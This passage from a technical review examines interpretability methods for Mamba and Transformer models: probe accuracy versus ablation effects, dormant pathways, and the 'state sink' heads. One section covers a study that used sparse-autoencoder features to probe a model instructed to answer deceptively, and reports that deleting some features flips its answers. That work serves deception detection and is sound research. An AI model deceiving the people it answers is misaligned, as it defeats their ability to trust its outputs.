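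Patching gives the opposite impression of these late layers. Copying the output of layer 22 from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap in the correct answer's logit, on both parity and brackets. The two results are compatible because a patch replaces the whole vector, including every copy of the answer, linear or not, while the deletion removes one direction and leaves the other copies in place.

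The first version of the paper interpreted the single-direction results differently. It took large drops as evidence that the directions were necessary. It attributed the near-zero drops in Mamba's last layers to Mamba spreading its answer over so many directions that deleting any one had little effect. It also reported that deleting one direction caused a drop of less than 5% at every layer of Mamba.

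The second version attributes this absence of a fragile layer to probing one tensor and ablating another. Layer 19 stands out once both operations use the same tensor. The revision keeps the idea of redundant copies, which the refitted probes support directly, but a near-zero drop no longer counts as evidence about what the model needs. An appendix still reports parity drops of 19% for the small Mamba and 32% for the small Transformer, which are inconsistent with the main text's range of 0 to 4.9%.

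Ties between layers can also distort the results. On brackets, the small Mamba's probe reaches 100% in more than one layer, and automatically picking the best layer gave layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Deleting the direction lowered performance by 12 to 14% in layer 2 and had no effect in layer 3, so the average made the four models look different when only the choice of layer differed. *Refit the Probe* avoids this by using the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best score.

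### Why accuracy and influence diverge

A probe's accuracy and the effect of an intervention can disagree for several reasons, each of which calls for a different check.

| Reason | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unused information | The property is decodable, but later layers don't read it | Patch in its value from another prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| Redundant copies | The deletion leaves other copies intact | Refit the probe after the deletion |
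| Low-variance direction | The deletion hardly changes the activation | Compare the variance along the probe's direction with that along random ones |
| Nonlinear encoding | No linear probe works, but the model can still read the property | Fit a nonlinear probe after the erasure |
| Dormant pathway | A patch works through a route that is normally inactive | Patch only the part of the direction that later layers read |

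Standardising the activations before fitting a probe can produce a low-variance direction. To convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, the researcher divides them by the coordinates' standard deviations, which inflates the weights of coordinates that barely vary. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the probe gives them standardised weights of 1 and 0.1, so it relies mostly on the first. On the original scale the weights are 1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate, and deleting it leaves 99% of the first.

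This seems to have affected the pretrained Mamba on parity. On average, the activations varied no more along its probe's direction than along a random one, whereas in most other combinations they varied tens of times more. The 0.02% drop from deleting that direction is therefore very little evidence about whether the model uses parity. *Refit the Probe* disregards single-direction results when the variance along the probe's direction is less than three times the variance along a random one.

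It is harder to show that a model doesn't use a piece of information, because it might use it at another position or for another output. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a Transformer, the task of archiving log files without touching any that were locked. Background events sometimes locked or unlocked a file. When the model acted without first reasoning in writing, it tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of these attempts, the history stated that the file was locked and nothing had changed since. On similar prompts, the model answered direct questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly. It could report that a file was locked but didn't reliably act on that fact, although it may have looked up the lock only when a question prompted it to.

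Activations were also patched between two versions of a history that differed in whether one file was locked. Patching activations in the history, before the final prompt, recovered up to 57% of the difference in how likely the model was to move the file. The same patch recovered much less of the difference in the model's answer to the question. That answer depended mainly on middle-layer activations at the question's own tokens. Information about the lock that a probe finds at one position may therefore affect one of these outputs but not the other.

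Another experiment in *Refit the Probe* tested whether models keep information that their task doesn't require. It used four types of bracket, sorted into two groups, and trained small models to predict only the group of the most recent unclosed bracket. Probes then recovered the exact type with up to 59% accuracy in the Transformer and 51% in Mamba. The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 25%, but knowing the group is enough to reach 50%, so only the Transformer shows any sign of having kept the exact type.

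### The dispute over dormant pathways

When a model holds redundant copies of a property, an intervention can have no effect even though the model uses that property. The reverse problem occurs when an intervention works by activating a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use. In the earlier "Lucas" and "Lauren" example, which illustrated *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a patch changed the answer by activating a coordinate that is otherwise always 0.

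In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the paper's description of such results as illusions. They argued that the paper's definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that everyone would consider sound, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how the paper trained and evaluated its patches.

Networks usually spread a property over many units, so nearly any useful direction includes some part that later layers ignore. This alone doesn't make a patch misleading. A patch is suspect when the part that has an effect doesn't differ between the two original runs. In the example with the names, the effective coordinate is 0 in both runs, so patching it alone would change nothing. If the effective part differs between the runs and produces the same change when patched alone, the model probably uses it.

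### Choosing a better direction than the probe's

A researcher can use the mean difference instead of the probe's direction. The mean difference is the average activation when the property is present minus the average when it is absent. Mouseli and Moayedi cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found that mean-difference directions tend to have larger causal effects than those from logistic regression.

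A probe's direction and the mean difference can point in different directions. For example, suppose the activation is (y + n, n), where n is unrelated to y and averages zero. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and gives exactly y. Its direction is therefore proportional to (1, −1), while the mean difference points along (1, 0).

| Direction deleted | What remains | What is left of y |
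|---|---|---|
| Probe, (1, −1) | (y/2 + n, y/2 + n) | Half of it, in both coordinates |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | (0, n) | Nothing |

So the perfectly accurate probe gives the worse direction to delete. The mean difference has this advantage for any property with two values, because deleting it makes the two averages equal, and logistic regression then assigns zero weights, as in the normalisation example. Deleting one direction can therefore be enough for linear erasure, if it is the right one. The averages match exactly only on the prompts used to compute them, so the researcher still needs to fit a new probe on other prompts. For parity, deleting the mean difference would be a much smaller intervention than deleting a subspace of up to 256 directions, though nonlinear copies of parity would survive either one.

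### Breaking a probe into sparse features

A probe's direction can also combine several things that a model treats differently. Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate them. This is a network that approximates an activation h as a sum of learned directions d_i, each multiplied by a strength f_i, with most strengths at zero on any given prompt. The probe's score then splits into one contribution per feature:

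w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

One study examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Transformer instructed to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The study ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by |w·d_i|, the weight the probe gives each feature, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features with the largest probe weights were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

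They then deleted different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features with the largest probe weights are a poor choice partly because a large weight has no effect when the feature is inactive. The 16 features in the first row were chosen by their strengths f_i as well as their weights, and deleting them flips almost as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction, which flips 18.1%. The size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows, since removing the features with the largest probe weights changed the activation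 more than twice as much.

The gap was narrower on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to rank the features. Deleting 28 features that were high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, while deleting 28 that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%.

Deleting more features didn't always flip more answers. The share of flipped answers rose to 31% when 96 features from both rankings were deleted, then fell to 10% when all 126 were, because the last features deleted had pushed the answer the other way.

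The flips also don't show that the deletion removed the model's knowledge of which statements were true. In one test, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False". Setting a feature to zero instead of its average can push the model toward the same answer for every statement. So Tiwari and colleagues describe the result as control over the output, not as a return to honesty.

### Deleting most of a layer

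In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected units in Mamba by how much their activations varied across texts, without using a probe for a particular property. They called these units delta-sensitive, after the step size Δ, and checked them by setting them to zero and measuring next-token accuracy. They kept 668 of the 768 units in the 130-million-parameter Mamba.

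Mohan and colleagues disturbed delta-sensitive units in Mamba and measured how well it completed factual statements. Perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, from 40 to 231 for capitals and from 35 to 51 for continents. In a Transformer of similar size, the corresponding intervention lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. They take this as evidence that factual prediction in Mamba depends strongly on its recurrent dynamics.

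But 668 units make up 87% of the layer. Any other set of 668 would share at least 568 of them, so even a size-matched control would do little to separate the effect of the selected units from that of the rest. The damage shows that the model needs much of what this layer carries, but it can't establish that these units store facts in particular.

Mohan and colleagues also multiplied the selected units by 2 or 5 instead of deleting them. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, and raised Mamba's accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text from 84% to 92%. The gain is evidence that the strength of these activations limits performance. To find out whether the model now reads a stored fact more reliably, a researcher would still have to swap that fact for another in the recurrent state, with and without the scaling, and compare how much the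 answer changed.

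## Heads selected by a probe and the mechanism they were taken to reveal

Probes also help researchers choose which components to study. A researcher finds the units that respond most strongly to some kind of token, names them after it, and treats them as the part of the model that handles those tokens. Jiang and Zhang tested this practice on what they call the state sink, the unusually large step sizes that Mamba gives to boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker.

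The name "state sink" refers to the attention sink, the large share of attention that Transformers give to the first token. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so any attention it doesn't need has to go somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it. Step sizes have no such constraint, but large ones could clear the old state at the boundary between two texts. If that is the purpose of the state sink, the model should depend on the units that respond most to boundary tokens.

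### Sorting units with a threshold

The "probe" in this study is a threshold rule, not a trained classifier. Jiang and Zhang ran 30 Wikipedia documents through several Mamba models and recorded the value to which each unit applies the softplus function to get its step size. A unit is a channel in Mamba-1 and a head in Mamba-2. They averaged this value separately over start-of-text markers, newlines, punctuation and words that follow a space, then subtracted the unit's average over a reference set of other tokens from each result. A unit passes the test for a token class if the difference exceeds 0.5.

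Units that pass for exactly one class are specialists, units that pass for two are dual, and units that pass for three or four are generalists. The rest are silent. Most of the experiments concern the start-of-text specialists, called simply "specialists" from here on. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, 254 of the 5,120 heads (5%) are specialists and 1,810 (35%) are dual. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, each group makes up about 30% of the channels.

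A head can qualify as dual by passing the threshold for any two classes, so it may not respond to the start of a text at all. A specialist's step size there doesn't have to be large, either. Jiang and Zhang justify the threshold of 0.5 by noting that softplus turns 0.5 into a step size of 0.97, but they apply the threshold to a difference between averages. A unit whose average rises from −5 to −4 passes easily, although its step size only rises from 0.007 to 0.018.

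At the start-of-text marker, a unit's response can only come from the input, because no tokens precede the marker and the stored recurrent state is empty in every layer. At a newline, by contrast, a deep layer's input may already contain information from hundreds of earlier tokens.

Other measures of a sink select mostly different units. Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists with the top units on four such measures, including how long a unit's state survives and how often its step size is large. They had predicted an overlap above 0.4 (shared units divided by units in either set) on at least three of the four. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance.

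In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) measured a sink through hidden attention instead. They sampled 200 channels from each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B and counted those where the first token's score exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position. They also analysed a simplified Mamba with no short convolution or output gate, and for their main theorem they used one step size for all channels. They proved that, for almost every starting point, the vectors of later tokens converge with depth to the first token's vector or to its opposite.

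The hidden attention weight on the first token is large only if the step size there is large and what the token wrote to the state survives. Large step sizes at later newlines weaken what it wrote. Jiang and Zhang found signs of this conflict in the two larger Mamba-2 models, where heads that often have large step sizes tend to keep their state less well (a correlation of −0.44). They found no such relation in Mamba-1. A unit can therefore be a strong sink by one measure, step size or hidden attention weight, and a weak one by the other.

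### Channels in Mamba-1

To find out whether the model depends on the specialists, Jiang and Zhang silenced them in every layer by setting their output gates to zero and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start-of-text marker. They then repeated the test with equal-sized random sets of other units. The effects below are the rise in loss from silencing the specialists minus the rise from silencing the random sets, so a negative effect means the specialists mattered less than random units.

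For Mamba-1, the effect was +3.76 nats at 130 million parameters and +2.13 at 2.8 billion. To see whether the same channels matter in other kinds of text, Jiang and Zhang kept the sets they had chosen on Wikipedia and tested them on the Pile, which includes code, books and web pages. The effects were +3.76 and +1.64. The label is accurate in this test, because channels chosen for their response to the start of a text do matter for what comes right after it.

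The heads' location changes with model size. The first layer accounts for 46% of the effect in the small model but only 13% in the large one.

The test provides little evidence about memory, though. Three layers of four-token convolutions can span all the tokens a model needs to predict the first eight. The specialists could therefore affect these predictions without reading from the recurrent state.

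### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

The specialists in Mamba-2 also passed this test, with effects of +1.12 nats at 1.3 billion parameters and +1.84 at 2.7 billion. This result is not enough to identify them as the state-sink circuit. Jiang and Zhang also chose an equal number of heads by highest activation, whether or not they responded to only one class. At 2.7 billion parameters, this top-activation set shares just 13 heads with the 254 specialists, and silencing it does at least as much damage.

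A head that responds strongly to the start of a text may well respond to newlines too, in which case the specialist rule excludes it. This makes the small overlap less surprising.

But the 13 shared heads could still account for most of the effect of the two sets of 254 heads. Jiang and Zhang tested this by silencing the shared heads alone, and then each set without them. The table gives the effects in nats on Wikipedia text, for the tokens after the start marker and for predicting newlines. The smaller model has 251 specialists, 11 of them shared.

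| Heads silenced | Start, 1.3B | Start, 2.7B | Newline, 1.3B | Newline, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 6.79 |
| All top-activation heads | 3.22 | 2.40 | 8.24 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | 0.82 | −1.29 | 6.58 |
| Top-activation heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | −0.16 | 3.53 | 1.68 |

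The specialists' effects in the first row are a little smaller than in the main comparison, presumably because the random control heads were different.

For tokens after the start marker, the 13 shared heads of the larger model have about three-quarters of the specialists' effect and half of the top-activation set's. The other 241 top-activation heads have no more effect than random heads. In the smaller model, the 240 specialists that aren't shared have less effect than random heads. So once the shared heads are excluded, at most one of the two sets matters in each model for these tokens. Two sets with no heads in common both have clear effects only for newlines in the larger model, where the effects are 6.58 and 1.68 nats.

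The result therefore supports a narrower claim than "two nearly separate sets do the same job". The specialists still can't be called the circuit, because most of them are dispensable in the smaller model and a different set matters more. Both rules also select a few of the same heads, which would be the natural ones to study next. In the larger model, the separate effects of 1.26 and −0.16 sum to much less than the 2.40 that the whole top-activation set produces. The other heads may matter mainly once the shared ones are gone, as backup components do.

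Searches for circuits in other language models give similar results. A circuit here is a small part of the network that can perform a task by itself. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that repeated searches find circuits that perform well but have very little structure in common. One of these circuits has only three connections, none of which is essential. The paper attributes this to superposition.

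*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 circuits from five models. On average, the circuits kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model. Circuits found on different groups of inputs overlapped about as much as circuits found by repeating the search within one group. Much of the difference in structure therefore came from the search itself, which can choose arbitrarily among parts that do the same work.

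In Jiang and Zhang's results, silencing either set of heads raises the loss on newlines. This could be because both sets do the same thing or because the prediction needs two different things. Silencing the heads shows only that the prediction gets worse without them, but exchanging activations between prompts, one set at a time, could help to tell which explanation is right.

### Detection and execution

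The study's first version gave a different account. *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026) divided the Mamba-2 state sink into two functions spread over the same network. The many dual heads handled detection, which recognises boundaries, and the few specialists handled execution, which acts on them. On this account, a probe for specialists alone would miss most of the heads involved.

Part of the evidence was the cosine similarity between two lists of values for the same set of heads. One list gave each head's average value before softplus at start-of-text markers, and the other gave its average at newlines. The cosine is close to 1 if the heads with high values in one list also have high values in the other. It was 0.89 to 0.90 for the dual heads and only 0.53 to 0.54 for the specialists, which seemed to show that dual heads treat the two kinds of boundary alike.

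The first version included a control. There are several times as many dual heads as specialists, so Jiang drew random subsets of the dual heads, each the same size as the specialist set, and the cosine stayed the same. This ruled out set size as an explanation, but the control compared dual heads only with other dual heads.

For the revision, Jiang and Zhang drew the same number of heads at random from the same layers. These had similarity scores of 0.82 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.86 in the 2.7-billion-parameter one. Generalist heads, which were not selected for responding to exactly two classes, scored 0.90 and 0.91. So most of the dual heads' similarity is a general property of step sizes in these models. Jiang and Zhang credit a reviewer with pointing out that the original argument was circular.

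The specialists' low cosine score is also partly circular. A head that passes the test for both newlines and start-of-text markers does not count as a specialist, so the rule excludes the heads that would have raised the score.

Jiang and Zhang also fitted a linear classifier to predict, from the values before softplus, whether the next token was a start marker, a newline, punctuation or another word. It was equally accurate with the dual heads and the specialists, at more than 99%, so it didn't separate the two groups either.

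They do differ in the effect of silencing them. The table gives the effects in nats, again compared with random sets of equal size.

| Heads silenced | Tokens predicted | 1.3B, Wikipedia | 1.3B, Pile | 2.7B, Wikipedia | 2.7B, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | After the start marker | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Dual | After the start marker | −0.40 | −0.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Specialists | Newlines | 3.11 | 0.75 | 7.42 | 1.57 |
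| Dual | Newlines | −1.08 | −0.21 | −5.79 | 0.53 |

The dual heads have the smaller effect in every column, even though there are three to seven times as many of them. Most of the −5.79 comes from the damage done by silencing the control's 1,810 random heads, so it does not show that the dual heads strongly obstruct the prediction of newlines. When Jiang and Zhang silenced the dual heads in another test, the loss on newlines fell by only 0.87 nats, so silencing the random heads must have raised it by about 5.

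That other test is also evidence against the division into detection and execution. Silencing the specialists raised the loss on newlines by 7.50 nats. If the specialists relied on the dual heads to recognise boundaries, silencing the dual heads should also have raised the loss substantially, but the loss fell slightly. Once the specialists were silent, silencing the dual heads as well should have made no further difference. But silencing both groups raised the loss by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63 expected from adding their separate effects. The dual heads seem to support newline prediction independently when the specialists are missing.

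The word "detection" suggested a role that the evidence didn't establish. Every head's step size depends on its layer's current input, so every head responds to some input pattern in this sense, but that doesn't make it an input-pattern detector. For example, a head might have a large step size at a newline, which clears its state, while its output over the next hundred tokens depends on the text stored after the newline.

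To call a head a boundary detector, a researcher would have to swap its input and its old state between prompts separately and find that only the input matters. Showing that the head plays a role in a larger mechanism would also require evidence that some later component uses its output. Jiang and Zhang's six interventions set gates, step sizes or inputs to fixed values, and none of them swaps a state between prompts. The evidence against "detection" therefore doesn't show that the dual heads are state readouts.

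### Changing the step size or silencing the output

In Mamba-2, changing the step sizes of the selected heads had much less effect than silencing the heads' output. Changing the step sizes moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output moved it by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats, and the confidence intervals for the two effects are more than a nat apart. Large step sizes define the state sink, so if they were what mattered, changing them should have reproduced the effect of silencing the heads.

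The interpretation depends on how the intervention works. Jiang and Zhang call it "delta_zero", which could describe at least three operations. The table shows the effect of each on an invented head with A = −1 whose learned bias alone gives a step size of 0.01.

| What becomes zero | Resulting step size | Old state kept | Weight of the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step size itself | 0 | 100% | 0 |
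| The whole value before softplus | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Only the input-dependent part of that value | 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 |

In Mamba-2, the label means the last of these. The head still writes and forgets at the rate its bias sets, but no longer adjusts that rate to the token. In Mamba-1, the same label means a different operation, so the results for the two architectures aren't comparable.

"Gate_one" has the same problem. In Mamba-2 it sets the output gate's multiplier to 1, but in Mamba-1 it sets the value before the SiLU function to 1, which gives a multiplier of 0.73. Applying it to the Mamba-1 specialists raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 26.6 nats in the small model and 19.9 in the large one. Jiang and Zhang interpret this as a stronger version of the effect of silencing the specialists. But guessing uniformly among a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8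 nats. Rises this large mean that the model gives the correct tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would, which is more likely to come from activations far outside their normal range than from a stronger version of the same effect.

The two ways of silencing a head have the same result. One sets the output gate to zero, so the head's output is zero. The other, "u_zero", sets the head's input x to zero for every token, so its state stays empty, the direct path D x is zero, and the output is again zero. Agreement between the two confirms that the code works, but it isn't further evidence about the heads.

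The comparison with the step size is also uneven, because silencing removes everything a head does, including any output unrelated to boundaries, whereas the change in step size leaves the head running at an ordinary rate. This difference in strength explains some of the gap between 0.16 and several nats. Still, the small effect of changing the step size shows that these predictions depend little on the selected heads adjusting their step sizes to the token. The feature used to select the heads is therefore not the main reason the model depends on them.

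Step sizes do matter in Mamba-2, since exchanging them at ten digits was enough to restore or destroy the recall of a phone number. The start of a text is also a poor place to look for an effect of forgetting, because the state is empty when the model reads the marker and a large step size has nothing to clear.

### Finding a needle

A retrieval test required the models to recall information from much further back. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact, the "needle", at one of three depths in a text of 1,024 tokens and asked for it at the end. The intact 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 each retrieved it in all 30 trials, but neither did in any trial once the specialists were silenced.

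At two of the three depths, the needle is hundreds of tokens from the question, farther than the 193 tokens that convolutions can span in 64 layers, so at least one layer must keep the needle in its state. The table gives the success rates, including those for texts of 2,048 tokens.

| Units silenced | Mamba-1, 1,024 | Mamba-1, 2,048 | Mamba-2, 1,024 | Mamba-2, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
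| Specialists | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random units, same number | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| High-magnitude non-specialists, same number | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Dual heads | not reported | not reported | 40% | 27% |

Silencing the same number of random units leaves retrieval intact in both models, so the collapse isn't due merely to the number of units lost. For a stricter control, Jiang and Zhang silenced the non-specialists in each layer whose values before softplus had the largest average magnitude. Retrieval survived in Mamba-2 but collapsed in Mamba-1, just as it had when the specialists were silenced. Mamba-1's specialists are therefore not the only channels that retrieval needs, and the close match between label and effect after the start marker doesn't extend to this task.

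The control is less strict than it sounds because magnitude ignores the sign. A head with a value of −6 counts as stronger than one with a value of 1, although their step sizes are 0.0025 and 1.31. Some of the high-magnitude heads may therefore barely write to their state. A better test would match heads by how much silencing them changes the residual stream. The reported conditions also leave out the top-activation heads, which would be a useful comparison because they rival the specialists on ordinary text.

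The collapse also does not show that the specialists store or read the needle. With Mamba-2's specialists silenced, the loss on the answer was 9.70 nats per token, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing. A model that had lost only the needle but could still produce the right kind of answer should have done much better. The result fits a general breakdown at least as well as a specific failure of memory. By contrast, silencing seven times as many dual heads still left the model able to answer in 40% of the shorter trials.

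Swapping the specialists' states between two texts with different needles would be a more specific test. If the model then answered with the needle from the other text, these heads would be carrying the needle. Otherwise, they would more likely be supporting retrieval in some other way, for example by keeping the residual stream in its usual range.

### One step size for a whole head

Jiang and Zhang suggest that the labels work less well in Mamba-2 because all the channels of a head share one step size. In Mamba-1, one channel can respond to the start of a text and its neighbour to newlines, but a Mamba-2 head may respond to several kinds of boundary at once. That would fit the small share of specialists and the large share of dual heads. In the first version, they asserted that sharing forces heads to combine roles, but in the revision they say only that it could push them to.

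They checked whether grouping alone could produce these shares. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, they put channels into random groups, averaged the values in each group and applied the same threshold. The share of specialists was 29.4% for single channels and 29.2% for groups of 64, while the dual share fell from 29.6% to 28.0%. Grouping did not bring either share close to Mamba-2's, which were 5.0% for specialists and 35.4% for dual.

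Averaging over random channels therefore doesn't explain the difference, but this is weak evidence that sharing step sizes does. The average of 64 random channels is close to the average of the whole layer, and Jiang and Zhang found that all the groups in a layer then tend to get the same label. Unlike the channels in a random group, those in a Mamba-2 head learned to work with a common step size during training. The two architectures also differ in state size and in where they compute their step sizes. Training two otherwise identical models, one with shared step sizes and one without, would test the explanation directly.

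Using heads as the unit isn't enough to create the pattern of several overlapping sets, as a comparison with Transformers shows. In four Pythia models, silencing the heads that attend to the start of the text had effects of +0.59 to +2.22 nats on Wikipedia text, but Jiang and Zhang found no comparable pattern.

The study's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about which heads are selected. They reflect variation between the 30 test documents, and the Mamba-2 comparisons use 30 random control sets, but the selection depends on another sample of 30 documents and on the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 changes the specialists' effect on newlines in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from +3.11 nats to −1.70 on Wikipedia text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model the effect is steadier, between +5.26 and +8.17 nats for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

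Bhattacharya selects state entries rather than heads, and shows how much a selection can depend on the text used to make it. Entries chosen on the first half of each passage did better on the second half than a fixed selection. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, however, the gain was only a quarter of the gain from choosing them on the second half itself. For the state sink, choosing the specialists again from each resampled set of documents would let the intervals include the uncertainty from selecting them.
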